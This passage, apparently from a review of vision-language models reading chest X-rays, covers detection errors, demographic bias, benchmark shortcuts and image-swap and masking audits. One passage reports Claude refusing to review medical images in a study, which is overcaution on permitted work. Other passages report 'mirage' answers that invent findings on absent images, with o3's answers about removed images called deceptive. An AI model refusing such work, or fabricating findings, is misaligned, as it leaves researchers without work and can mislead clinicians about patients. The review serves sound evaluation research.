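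The models are also poor at finding lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. Researchers in Zurich tested six models on 247 films with CT-based labels, and the most sensitive found 27.3% of the nodules, according to DQBM's *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules*. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* names the best model as LLaVA-Rad and the worst as CheXpert Plus, which found one nodule in 154 cases.

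CT is a hard standard for anyone reading an X-ray because it shows abnormalities that X-rays don't. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* cites a study of emergency departments in which X-rays revealed only 43.5% of the lung opacities seen on CT. It also cites a study in which emergency doctors' sensitivity for individual abnormalities ranged from 20% to 64.9%, with senior radiologists as the reference. Unless human readers are tested on the same X-rays, it is impossible to tell how much of a model's low sensitivity for nodules is due to the model and how much is due to the limits of X-rays.

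### Tubes and lines

In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026) compared models with human readers. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about four devices on 4,813 chest X-rays from the public RANZCR CLiP collection. The devices were breathing tubes, feeding tubes, central venous catheters (lines into a large vein near the heart) and Swan-Ganz catheters (which run through the heart into the artery of the lung).

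The models were moderately good at detecting some devices. Gemini detected 91.2% of the breathing tubes, with a specificity of 88.7%. But no model detected more than 57% of the feeding tubes, and detection rates for Swan-Ganz catheters ranged from 2% to 24%.

All three models performed at about chance when judging whether a device was in the right place, with a balanced accuracy of 41% to 53%. Claude missed all 10 misplaced breathing tubes, all 38 misplaced feeding tubes and 98% of the 347 misplaced central catheters, even though it was prompted to choose "abnormal" when in doubt. Gemini flagged 6 of the 10 misplaced breathing tubes, but its balanced accuracy implies that it also flagged more than half of the correctly placed ones.

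Two radiologists read 377 of the films on ordinary laptops, without zooming in. Their balanced accuracy for the presence of a breathing tube was 97%, against 84% for Gemini, the best model. Güzel and colleagues scored answers about position by their correlation with the reference answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The radiologists scored 0.26 to 0.63 and the models 0.00 to 0.10. Both radiologists are authors of the study, but they read the films without seeing the reference answers or the models' answers. The task was hard for them too, and their agreement on misplaced feeding tubes had a kappa of only 0.29.

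The problem persists in newer open models. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (November 2026), Erickson and Salehi asked five models 11 yes-or-no questions about each of 500 RANZCR films. Two of the models, d1 and Clef (a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B), return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the study's chance-corrected scores.

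| Model | AUC | "Yes" answers (%) | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef 27B | 0.812 | 3 | 87.1 | 55 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.766 | 65 | 45.5 | 66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.709 | 31 | 69.8 | 60 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.689 | 57 | 53.4 | 63 |
| d1 3B | 0.534 | 55 | 45.1 | 52 |

The correct answer was "yes" for about 13% of the questions, so a model that always answered "no" would have had an accuracy of about 87%, the same as Clef's. Qwen3.8-27B was wrong more often than right, but it had the best balanced accuracy.

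All the models except d1 ranked films well on the questions about breathing tubes (AUC 0.73 to 0.97), but all five were close to chance on the position of central catheters. The breathing-tube scores may overstate the models' ability to judge a tube's position. Many films have no breathing tube, so a model can rank films fairly well on "Is there a misplaced breathing tube?" just by detecting whether a tube is present. Nearly every film in the collection has a central catheter, so detecting one doesn't help, and the model has to assess its position.

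### Small samples, older models and single prompts

Some of these results rest on very few patients. Gemini detected six of ten misplaced breathing tubes, which is compatible with a true sensitivity of 31% to 83%. GPT-4o's result of 20.8% in the 24 younger patients in Ankara is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 40%.

Most of the studies also used only one prompt, though the choice of prompt can greatly affect the results. Güzel and colleagues tried three prompts on 103 films, and GPT-4o's sensitivity for breathing tubes was 32% with the shortest prompt and 80% with one that told it to reason step by step. In the Taipei study, by contrast, ChatGPT-5's results did not differ significantly across three prompts, or when the test was repeated two months later with ChatGPT-5.2.

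Newer versions have replaced most of the commercial models in these studies, so the reported error rates are out of date. However, the November 2026 results suggest that judging a catheter's position is still difficult for models.

Failed requests can also make a model look better than it is. Güzel and colleagues had to drop 187 of their original 5,000 films because at least one model gave no usable answer, in many cases because Claude refused to review a medical image. The failure rate rose from 2.4% for films with one device to 9.3% for films with four, so the remaining films were somewhat easier than those of a typical intensive care unit.

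### Errors by clinical consequence

Some errors endanger patients far more than others, but a percentage of wrong answers counts them all equally. Lim and colleagues also graded reports by five medical models on the same 478 patients as the radiologists' reports from Seoul discussed earlier. Raters identified an unacceptable, clinically significant miss in 5.3% of ratings for AIRead, 16.8% for MedGemma, 24.5% for MAIRA-2, 25.9% for MedVersa and 43.0% for Lingshu, compared with 13.9% for the radiologists. AIRead is a commercial model, and one of the study's authors works for its maker.

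Missing an emergency is the most dangerous error, because the patient may go home untreated. One of the Seoul patients was a 26-year-old man with chest pain and a large pneumothorax on the right. Lingshu's report did not mention the pneumothorax, though the other four models described it.

An invented finding can lead to unnecessary treatment. MedVersa reported a pneumothorax in a 35-year-old man who instead had fluid around his heart and left lung. A doctor who believed the report might have considered a chest drain to remove air that was not there. In ProbMed, Gemini 1.5 Pro's more common error was accepting invented findings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's false reports of edema suggest that the later version still had this problem.

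Lim and colleagues separately counted another kind of invention, statements that no one could derive from a single frontal film, such as a comparison with an earlier X-ray that the model never received. These appeared in 0.3% of ratings for AIRead and 17.4% for MAIRA-2. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, quote similar figures from another reader study: 19.3% for MAIRA-2, 10.8% for Gemini 2.5 and 5.7% for an earlier model made by their own company.

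Naming the wrong side could lead a doctor to put a drain into the healthy half of the chest. This error seems rare for pneumothorax, since ChatGPT-5 named the correct side in more than 96% of the cases it detected. Those were mostly large pneumothoraces, however, and left or right is only a coarse description of location. *RadSight* reports that medical models often fail on the location, size and density of an abnormality, in both X-rays and CT scans.

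A model can misjudge a tube's position or mistake one device for another. Claude flagged none of the 38 misplaced feeding tubes, a serious failure because a feeding tube in the airway can deliver liquid food into the lung. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reported a breathing tube and no feeding tube on 32% of the films that had a feeding tube but no breathing tube. GPT-4o made this mistake on 12% and Claude on 4%. All three models were also 9 to 13 percentage points less accurate on films with several devices, which are common in intensive care.

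A model can also detect a shadow correctly and give the wrong cause. In the 26-year-old man, the trapped air had squeezed the lung into a dense white area. MedGemma reported the pneumothorax but suggested that the white area might be a tumour, an infection, fluid or consolidation. A doctor could lose time ruling these out. None of these studies gives a rate for this error, and yes-or-no questions about single findings can't reveal it because they don't require the model to explain the finding.

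### Differences between patients and between hospitals

Smaller pneumothoraces do not seem to explain GPT-4o's poor results in the younger Ankara patients. Fourteen of the 24 were large, and GPT-4o was right in all three attempts for only three of those 14. Bulut and colleagues suggest that children's films have lower contrast because hospitals use less radiation, and that few such cases appear in training data.

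Differences between men and women were smaller in Haupt and colleagues' study. All three models had a slightly higher AUC in men for cardiomegaly and edema, by 0.007 to 0.045. The largest gap was in Gemini 2.5 Pro's specificity for cardiomegaly, 49.3% in men and 40.5% in women, so the model more often reported an enlarged heart in women without one than in men without one. The study included 27 comparisons between the sexes (three models, three findings, three measures), so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

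The most detailed evidence on race concerns an older kind of model. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, which scores how well a film matches a phrase instead of writing answers. On 666 films from Stanford, it detected effusion about as well as three radiologists or better, but its sensitivity differed more between groups of patients than theirs did.

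In the much larger MIMIC-CXR collection, Yang and colleagues measured how often CheXzero classified a film with disease as "no finding". It made this error more often for women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients, and even more often for Black women. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. This suggests that CheXzero missed more disease in these groups because it was biased towards calling them healthy, and not only because it read their X-rays less accurately. The bias may have arisen because young patients in its training data were usually healthy. Missed diagnoses are equally harmful in either case, but adjusting the operating point (the score above which the model reports disease) could narrow a gap caused by bias and would not make the readings more accurate.

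Yang and colleagues also trained a linear probe on CheXzero's internal values. The probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists reading the same films did little better than chance. The model therefore has information about race that it could use, but this result doesn't show whether it uses that information.

A model can score similarly across groups and still score poorly. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025), which covers models similar to CheXzero, reports that the F1 score of one version of MedCLIP differed by 12.6 points between men and women. GLoRIA's gap was only 2.5 points, but its scores were no higher than about 51% in any group.

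There is less evidence about models that write their answers. *FairLLaVA* (2026) shows examples in which LLaVA-Rad reported a finding for a patient from one group but left it out for a patient from another. The examples come from the developers of a competing method, and the X-rays differ in other ways besides the patient's group.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* avoids that problem by keeping each case the same and changing only the stated race and sex. It tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases from across radiology, not just chest X-rays. Accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten instances with a basic prompt and in none with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. In four of the ten, accuracy was lower for Black patients. An even split among the four racial and ethnic groups would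 give two or three each, so ten differences are too few to show that Black patients fare worst.

Testing a model on films from another hospital can change its results even more than testing it on another group of patients. Güzel and colleagues repeated their device-detection test on 200 films from PadChest, the Spanish collection, and Claude's sensitivity for breathing tubes fell from 58% to 14%. The PadChest films were also converted differently before the models received them, so the change of hospital may not explain the whole drop.

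For central catheters, by contrast, specificity was higher on the PadChest films (64% to 70%) than on the RANZCR films (9% to 28%). The models may have mistaken other devices for central catheters, since 103 of the 106 RANZCR films without a central catheter showed some other device, whereas the researchers deliberately included films without any device when they sampled PadChest. Güzel and colleagues instead attribute the low RANZCR figures to the scarcity of films without a catheter, but this is a less likely explanation because a small sample makes a specificity estimate less precise without systematically lowering it.

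## Experiments that remove, swap or cover the X-ray

Researchers test whether a model's correct answers depend on the X-ray by keeping the question the same, changing the image and checking whether the answer changes.

### Answers about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) first tested models without images. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent the models only the text. They were looking for mirage answers, which confidently describe an image the model never received. These differ from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model invents details of an image it did receive.

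An answer counted as a mirage if GPT-5 found no mention of a missing image and no sign of doubt in it. On average, the models gave mirage answers more than 60% of the time. Course notes from the University of Virginia report rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. All three models have since been superseded.

In one example, the researchers asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching it. GPT-5 wrote a structured report describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size, and concluded there was no acute abnormality. If the X-ray of a patient with a pneumothorax had failed to upload, the doctor would have received a reassuring report with no hint that the image was missing.

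The rate of mirage answers depends on the prompt. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models gave mirage answers 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps reported a missing image more often than the interfaces programmers use, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed this advantage.

Training also affects how models respond when an image is missing. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI described rewarding the model for admitting that it lacked something it needed, such as an image. When OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the older o3. Asadi and colleagues still found high mirage rates in GPT-5, so either the training did not carry over well to their questions or the two tests measure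 different things.

*Hearsay* (2026) describes "hedged" mirages, which are hard to classify because the model admits in its written reasoning that it has no image but still fills in the diagnosis field of a form. A check of the written reasoning alone would miss the invented diagnosis, and hospital software that reads only the field would miss the admission. The invented diagnoses also varied with the patient demographics given in the text.

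### Why models invent images, and why the images show disease

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a skin mole and a pathology slide, 200 times each, again without attaching any images. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most common single responses, but responses naming a disease outnumbered the two combined. Some of the most common diagnoses, such as heart attack and melanoma, would call for urgent action. The prompt may have encouraged these diagnoses, since it said that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis". GPT-5, given a more neutral request, invented a normal chest X-ray.

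Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models learn. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer $A$, given a question $Q$ and an image $V$. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image, and show that the difference in training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

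the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. This can be very small. If half of all films showed a pneumothorax, a perfectly clear film would add 1 bit of information per question. If 2% did, it would add only 0.14 bits on average, because "no" is nearly always right anyway. A model trained on predictable answers therefore gains little by learning to read the film.

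Ordinary training data also contain no missing images, so nothing in training penalises a model for answering without one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had averaged over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv.$$

Here $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is how likely image $v$ is for question $q$, judging by the training data. Images tend to enter collections because they show something noteworthy, which would explain the lean towards disease. The averaging is assumed rather than directly observed, but an example in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) fits it. The model InternVL3-38B was given a blank image and a question from a chest dataset about where a "large hypodense mass" (one that looks dark on CT) was coming from. It answered that the mass came from the pituitary gland, which is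 in the head.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues next tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks were medical, including VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical ones were near the top of that range.

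These percentages overstate how much models can infer from the text, because they include lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions in this test were all yes-or-no. A model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy on average, even though it had inferred nothing from the text.

Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the amount the images added. Results elsewhere in the paper contradict this. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a general medical benchmark, it scored 38% without images and 77.8% with them. In both cases, the images added more than the model scored without them. A difference in prompts might explain the discrepancy, since naming the benchmark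 in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks. The name contains no medical information, so the increase suggests that the model had learned patterns in the benchmark or had seen some of its questions in training.

### The text-only model that topped ReXVQA

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on 100,000 public questions and answers from ReXVQA, the multiple-choice test on which MedGemma had outscored human readers. They removed all the images and needed only a single small computer for the training. The model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, has 3 billion parameters and came out about nine months before ReXVQA.

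They then tested it on ReXVQA's private questions. Given only the question and four options, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison, including some more than a hundred times larger. It also wrote explanations describing the X-rays it had never received, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

The text-only model outscored the human readers by more than 10% on average. Asadi and colleagues call these readers radiologists, but the readers in the study by Pal and colleagues were three residents, who averaged 70.9% on 200 cases. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would compare with qualified radiologists, even on this test.

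GPT-4o's role in creating ReXVQA helps explain how a text-only model could do so well. GPT-4o took each correct option from a report and invented the three wrong ones. If invented options tend to differ from real ones in length, detail or choice of disease, a model can learn the difference from 100,000 examples. It can also learn what reports usually mention or rule out, whereas the residents did not train on these examples.

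MedGemma's higher score than the residents' is therefore poor evidence that it reads films better than they do, since an even higher score was possible without any film. But the text-only model's score does not show that MedGemma ignored the films, because the text-only model was trained specifically for this test. A model without that training might not have learned the test's patterns and might have to rely on the image.

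### Guessing, and filtering out questions that need no image

Test-makers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses many such questions. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images, once without mentioning that the image was missing and once with a note that it had been removed and a request for a best guess. The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university subjects, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five.

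They propose that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the obvious content of the question. A model that behaves as if it has an image also uses patterns learned from similar questions, then describes an image that fits its answer. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and did not examine its internal workings. The request to guess also asked for a reason, which alone might have affected the score.

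Their filter, B-Clean, therefore doesn't tell the models that the images are missing. It works as follows:

1. Each model in the comparison answers every question without the image.
2. The researchers remove every question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an optional extra, they train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training set, then remove whatever else it can answer.
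4. The models answer the remaining questions with the images.

Asadi and colleagues applied the filter, without the optional step, to three benchmarks. The last three columns show accuracy with images, before and after filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
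| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

The filter removed about three-quarters of the questions, but many of those may have been good ones. If three models each guessed at random among five options, all three would miss a question $0.8^3 = 51\%$ of the time, so the filter would remove 49% of questions by chance alone. The filter also keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. That may be why GPT-5.1, even with the images, scored below the 20% expected from random guessing on the filtered MicroVQA.

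Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering. Filtering changed the rankings on two of the three benchmarks, but Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The two models that swapped places scored within about two points of each other after filtering, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

B-Clean would work poorly on yes-or-no questions about X-rays. If one model always answered "yes" without the image and another always answered "no", B-Clean would remove every question.

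A more general drawback of removing the image is that it puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. A model that invents an answer without an X-ray may still use the X-ray when it has one. The mirage rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on the image in ordinary use, though it is useful for predicting what happens when an upload fails.

### Swapping one patient's film for another's

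An image swap avoids this problem because the model still receives a real chest X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues used swaps in an audit of eight systems with 2,548 yes-or-no questions:

- 452 questions ask about a finding that is present and that a radiologist has marked with a box.
- 1,400 questions use films from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 13 findings, 50 films have it and 50 do not, and another 100 questions ask whether a normal film shows any acute abnormality.
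- 696 questions ask whether a sentence from a report describes the film. In 576 of them, the sentence contains a deliberate error.

The eight systems are three general multimodal models, two medical ones, two text-only controls and a classifier that uses only the image. For the questions about findings, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray either with another patient's X-ray that had the same label for the finding or with an X-ray that had the opposite label.

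Two measures cover the questions that a system originally answered correctly. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of those answers that stayed the same after the same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that changed after the opposite-label swap. If the labels were perfect, a system that reads films perfectly would score 100% on both. A system that ignores the film would have a UAR of 100% and an OFR of 0%.

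A system might also change its answers at random whenever the film changes. To allow for this, Lotfinia and colleagues calculate a third measure, the swap specificity premium:

$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (100 - \text{UAR}).$$

This score compares how often answers change when they should with how often they change when they shouldn't. It is about zero for a system that ignores the X-ray or changes its answers at random.

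For example, Gemma-4-26B, a general model from Google, kept 924 of 1,189 correct answers after the same-label swap (a UAR of 77.7%) and changed the other 22.3%. After the opposite-label swap, it changed 643 of 1,200 (an OFR of 53.6%). Its SSP on the questions it answered under all conditions was 30.9, so its answers did follow the label of the new film, but it kept nearly half of its correct answers when the label reversed.

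The table gives the results for all eight systems. Balanced accuracy covers the 1,976 questions that require the image, except for the classifier, which could answer only the 1,400 from MIMIC-CXR. The classifier's overall accuracy excludes the questions about report sentences.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | UAR (%) | OFR (%) | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B (general) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
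| Qwen3-VL-32B (general) | 65.0 | 61.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B (general) | 46.6 | 48.9 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 58.2 | 57.4 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 47.9 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 40.7 | 43.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 72.2 | 66.0 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

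LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, regardless of the X-ray. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers when the X-ray was swapped, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when it reversed. The other three multimodal models and the classifier used the image, but they changed only about half of their correct answers (48% to 60%) when the label reversed. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the swaps on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, and each system behaved broadly as it had before.

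A model that gives the same answer after the swap may have examined the new film and misread it, so these results don't show that the models ignored the film half the time. The average of UAR and OFR is a system's balanced accuracy on the replacement films, which is about 65% for Gemma. Some replacement films are probably also mislabelled, since the labels are text-mined. No radiologist took the swap test, but one with a sensitivity and specificity of 84% on the replacement films would still keep about one in six answers after the label reversed, about a third as many as the models kept.

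The average also combines very different results for individual findings. The four systems that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation when the label reversed. For atelectasis, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%.

An answer that follows the label may still not depend on the finding itself. The replacement film comes from a different patient, who may have different tubes, other diseases or a different view (AP instead of PA). When Lotfinia and colleagues counted only swaps between films with the same view, the SSP range across the four systems fell from 22.7–41.8 to 16.1–33.5. The view may therefore account for some of the changes. Using software to add or remove only the finding would give a cleaner test.

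### What the words alone can score

The text-only control MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, higher than two of the multimodal models. On the 452 questions about marked findings, it scored 91.8%, and it outscored Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 points on those that both answered. Its score was high because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. Every finding in that group is present, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%.

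On the MIMIC-CXR questions, where "yes" and "no" are more evenly mixed, the same pattern of answers scored 46.4%, less than the 53.6% for always answering "no". Its overall score leaves out 251 questions that it declined to answer without an image. Counting those as wrong lowers the overall score to 49.8%.

The questions about report sentences have the reverse problem. Most of the sentences contain an error, so a model can raise its accuracy by answering "no". Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B were about 29 points more accurate than the text-only control on these questions, but their balanced accuracy was not significantly different from the control's.

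One objection to this kind of audit is that knowing how common a disease is counts as legitimate evidence. Doctors use it too, and Bayes' rule shows how it should combine with the film:

$$\frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{film})}{P(\text{no finding} \mid \text{film})} = \frac{P(\text{finding})}{P(\text{no finding})} \times \frac{P(\text{film} \mid \text{finding})}{P(\text{film} \mid \text{no finding})}.$$

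A model that gives the same answer after its X-ray is swapped has not necessarily ignored the X-ray. Suppose that 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, and an X-ray shows a faint line that is 20 times as likely in a patient with one as in a patient without. The line raises the odds of a pneumothorax from 1:49 to 20:49, a probability of 29%. A careful reader who had to answer yes or no would therefore say "no" both to this X-ray and to a clear one, even after examining both.

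But this does not justify the text-only control's answers. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings, far more often than such findings occur in patients. More importantly, a doctor who asks about a pneumothorax can look up how common it is, but still needs the last term in the equation, which is the information this film adds. If a model gives the same answer for every film, that term is 1 and the answer is no use to the doctor, however often it is right.

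### A simple classifier does better

The best system in the audit, the RAD-DINO classifier, could not process language. It takes 768 numbers that describe the whole film and applies a separate logistic regression, a basic statistical method, for each finding. Its balanced accuracy on questions about findings was 68.5%, compared with 62.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B, the weakest of the multimodal models that used the image. Its balanced accuracy was also significantly higher than that of Gemma-4-26B, the best of those models, on the questions that required the image and that both systems could answer.

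The comparison favours the classifier in some ways. Lotfinia and colleagues trained it on text-mined labels from the same dataset, so it could learn that dataset's labelling patterns, but they didn't tune the multimodal models for the test. The classifier's training films also included most of the replacement films and 289 of the 1,400 MIMIC-CXR test films. Its balanced accuracy was 61.9% on those 289 and 66.9% on the rest, so there is no sign that the overlap helped there, though it may have helped with the swaps.

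Still, the classifier's results show that the films contained usable information that the multimodal models did not turn into correct answers. That information remained even though all the systems received the films at only 224 by 224 pixels, a size at which a thin pneumothorax line could easily disappear.

### Covering the finding

Swaps show whether a system uses the film but not which part of it. For the 452 films with a marked finding, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the marked box. The causal grounding rate is the percentage of correct answers that changed as a result. An unfamiliar black rectangle might change a model's answers wherever it is, so they also covered an area of the same size elsewhere, either in a far corner or, where possible, at the matching place on the other side of the chest. Subtracting the percentage of answers that changed under this second mask from the causal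 grounding rate estimates the effect of hiding the finding itself.

Gemma-4-26B changed 105 of its 352 correct answers (29.8%) when the mask covered the marked box, compared with 9.6% when the mask was at the matching place and 3.0% when it was in the corner. Hiding the finding therefore accounted for 20 to 27 percentage points. With the marked box covered, Gemma changed about half of its correct answers about edema and cardiomegaly, but only 9% of those about consolidation and 6% of those about effusion.

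It was also much more sensitive to the mask on PA films (72%) than on AP films (21%). It may rely on other signs in the sicker patients who have AP films, but the two groups also had different mixes of findings, which the comparison did not correct for.

A low grounding rate is not necessarily a fault. The classifier had the best accuracy but changed just 6.3% of its answers, perhaps because it uses the whole film. Two radiologists read 100 of the same films with and without the masks. When the mask covered the box, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three multimodal models that used the image fell between the two radiologists, at 20.5% to 27.7%.

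The radiologists were told to judge from the rest of the film if a rectangle hid what they needed. The first radiologist also considered only 50 of the 100 boxes accurate, so the mask often left part of the evidence visible. These results do not clearly show that the models rely on the wrong part of the image.

### Radiologists on the same questions

The radiologists and the systems differed most clearly in accuracy. On 200 films, half with the finding and half without, the two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

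Most of the gap came from false alarms. The systems that used the image detected roughly as many of the findings as the radiologists did, but they also answered "yes" on 40% to 49% of the films without the finding. The radiologists had an advantage because they saw the films at 512 by 512 pixels, but some of their correct readings may have been counted as wrong because the reference answers were text-mined.

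A second set of 80 films shows how a badly chosen test can reverse the ranking. Every film had the finding, so LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering "yes". The text-only control scored 83.8%, and the majority answer of three radiologists was right on 76.3%. A study that reported only this set could have claimed that an AI model outperformed radiologists.

The audit covers only models whose weights anyone can download, so its rates may not apply to GPT, Claude or Gemini. Other studies show that these closed models can use chest X-rays. In Haupt and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-5.4 was asked the same question about films with and without effusion, and it ranked those with effusion higher far more often than chance would predict. It is still unknown how often closed models change their answers when the X-ray is swapped, but anyone with suitable films can measure this, because the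 method needs only the models' answers.

Closed models may also differ in how they react to missing or irrelevant images, as the open ones did. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding when it was given no image, and usually said it could not answer because there was no chest when it was shown a photograph of a cat. Qwen3-VL-32B gave 64.3% of its correct answers again when the image was removed. When Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5-4B did answer a question about a finding from the cat photograph or from random noise, they always answered "no". Their accuracy under those two conditions therefore depended on how many of the correct answers were "no", and is little evidence of how they use real films.

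### Two kinds of mirage inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages in the internal values of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, while the models had an image. An answer alone doesn't show whether a model used the image, so they judged this indirectly by asking the same questions without the image. They labelled the original answer "mirage-like" if the model gave almost the same answer without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if it said it could not answer.

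They also reworded each question four times and picked pairs of versions about the same image in which one wording led to a mirage-like answer and the other did not. This kept a probe from succeeding just by recognising the topic.

On VQA-RAD, linear probes using values from the main pathway through the model's layers distinguished the two kinds of answer 72% to 75% of the time. A simple classifier given only the words of the answer did so 59% to 62% of the time. On two benchmarks with more informative questions, the probes' success rate fell to between 57% and 68%.

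Another type of probe reached 97% by using the difference between the model's internal values with and without the image. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the labels depend on whether the model's output included a statement that the image was missing, and the internal values include those from when the model was generating that statement.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. To measure how much the text helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ given the question $Q$ with its probability given an empty prompt $Q_\varnothing$ ("What is the answer?"):

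$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing).$$

A positive value means that the question makes the correct answer more likely. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, so the wording of the radiology questions tended to make the correct answer less likely. Yet mirage-like answers were common on VQA-RAD too, and were more common on questions where the text helped less. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was relying on a false image.

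They present the two kinds as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational. A stronger test would be to change the internal values that the probes detect and check whether the mirages stop. If the hypothesis is right, removing revealing questions from a benchmark would address only the first kind, and fixing the second would require changing the model.

Ahmed and colleagues tried one such change. They trained ten open models on questions paired with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from a different field, and taught the models to decline unless the image was the right one. The rate of mirage answers to blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages about blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved wrong images from the same field.

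A mix-up between two patients' chest X-rays would be especially hard to catch, because "Is there a pneumothorax?" makes sense for either film. The training also made models decline some questions they should have answered. Across four training runs of the same model, the model wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions with the right image.

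## Experiments that reword the question or add context

Besides swapping images, researchers have kept the X-ray the same and changed the text given to the model. Some experiments rephrase the question, which should never change the answer. Others add information that sometimes should change it, such as an earlier report.

In *Knowing or Guessing?*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues found that medical models were fragile when the same question was worded differently. PSF-Med, released in 2026, later tested this on a much larger scale for chest X-rays.

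### How PSF-Med rewords a question

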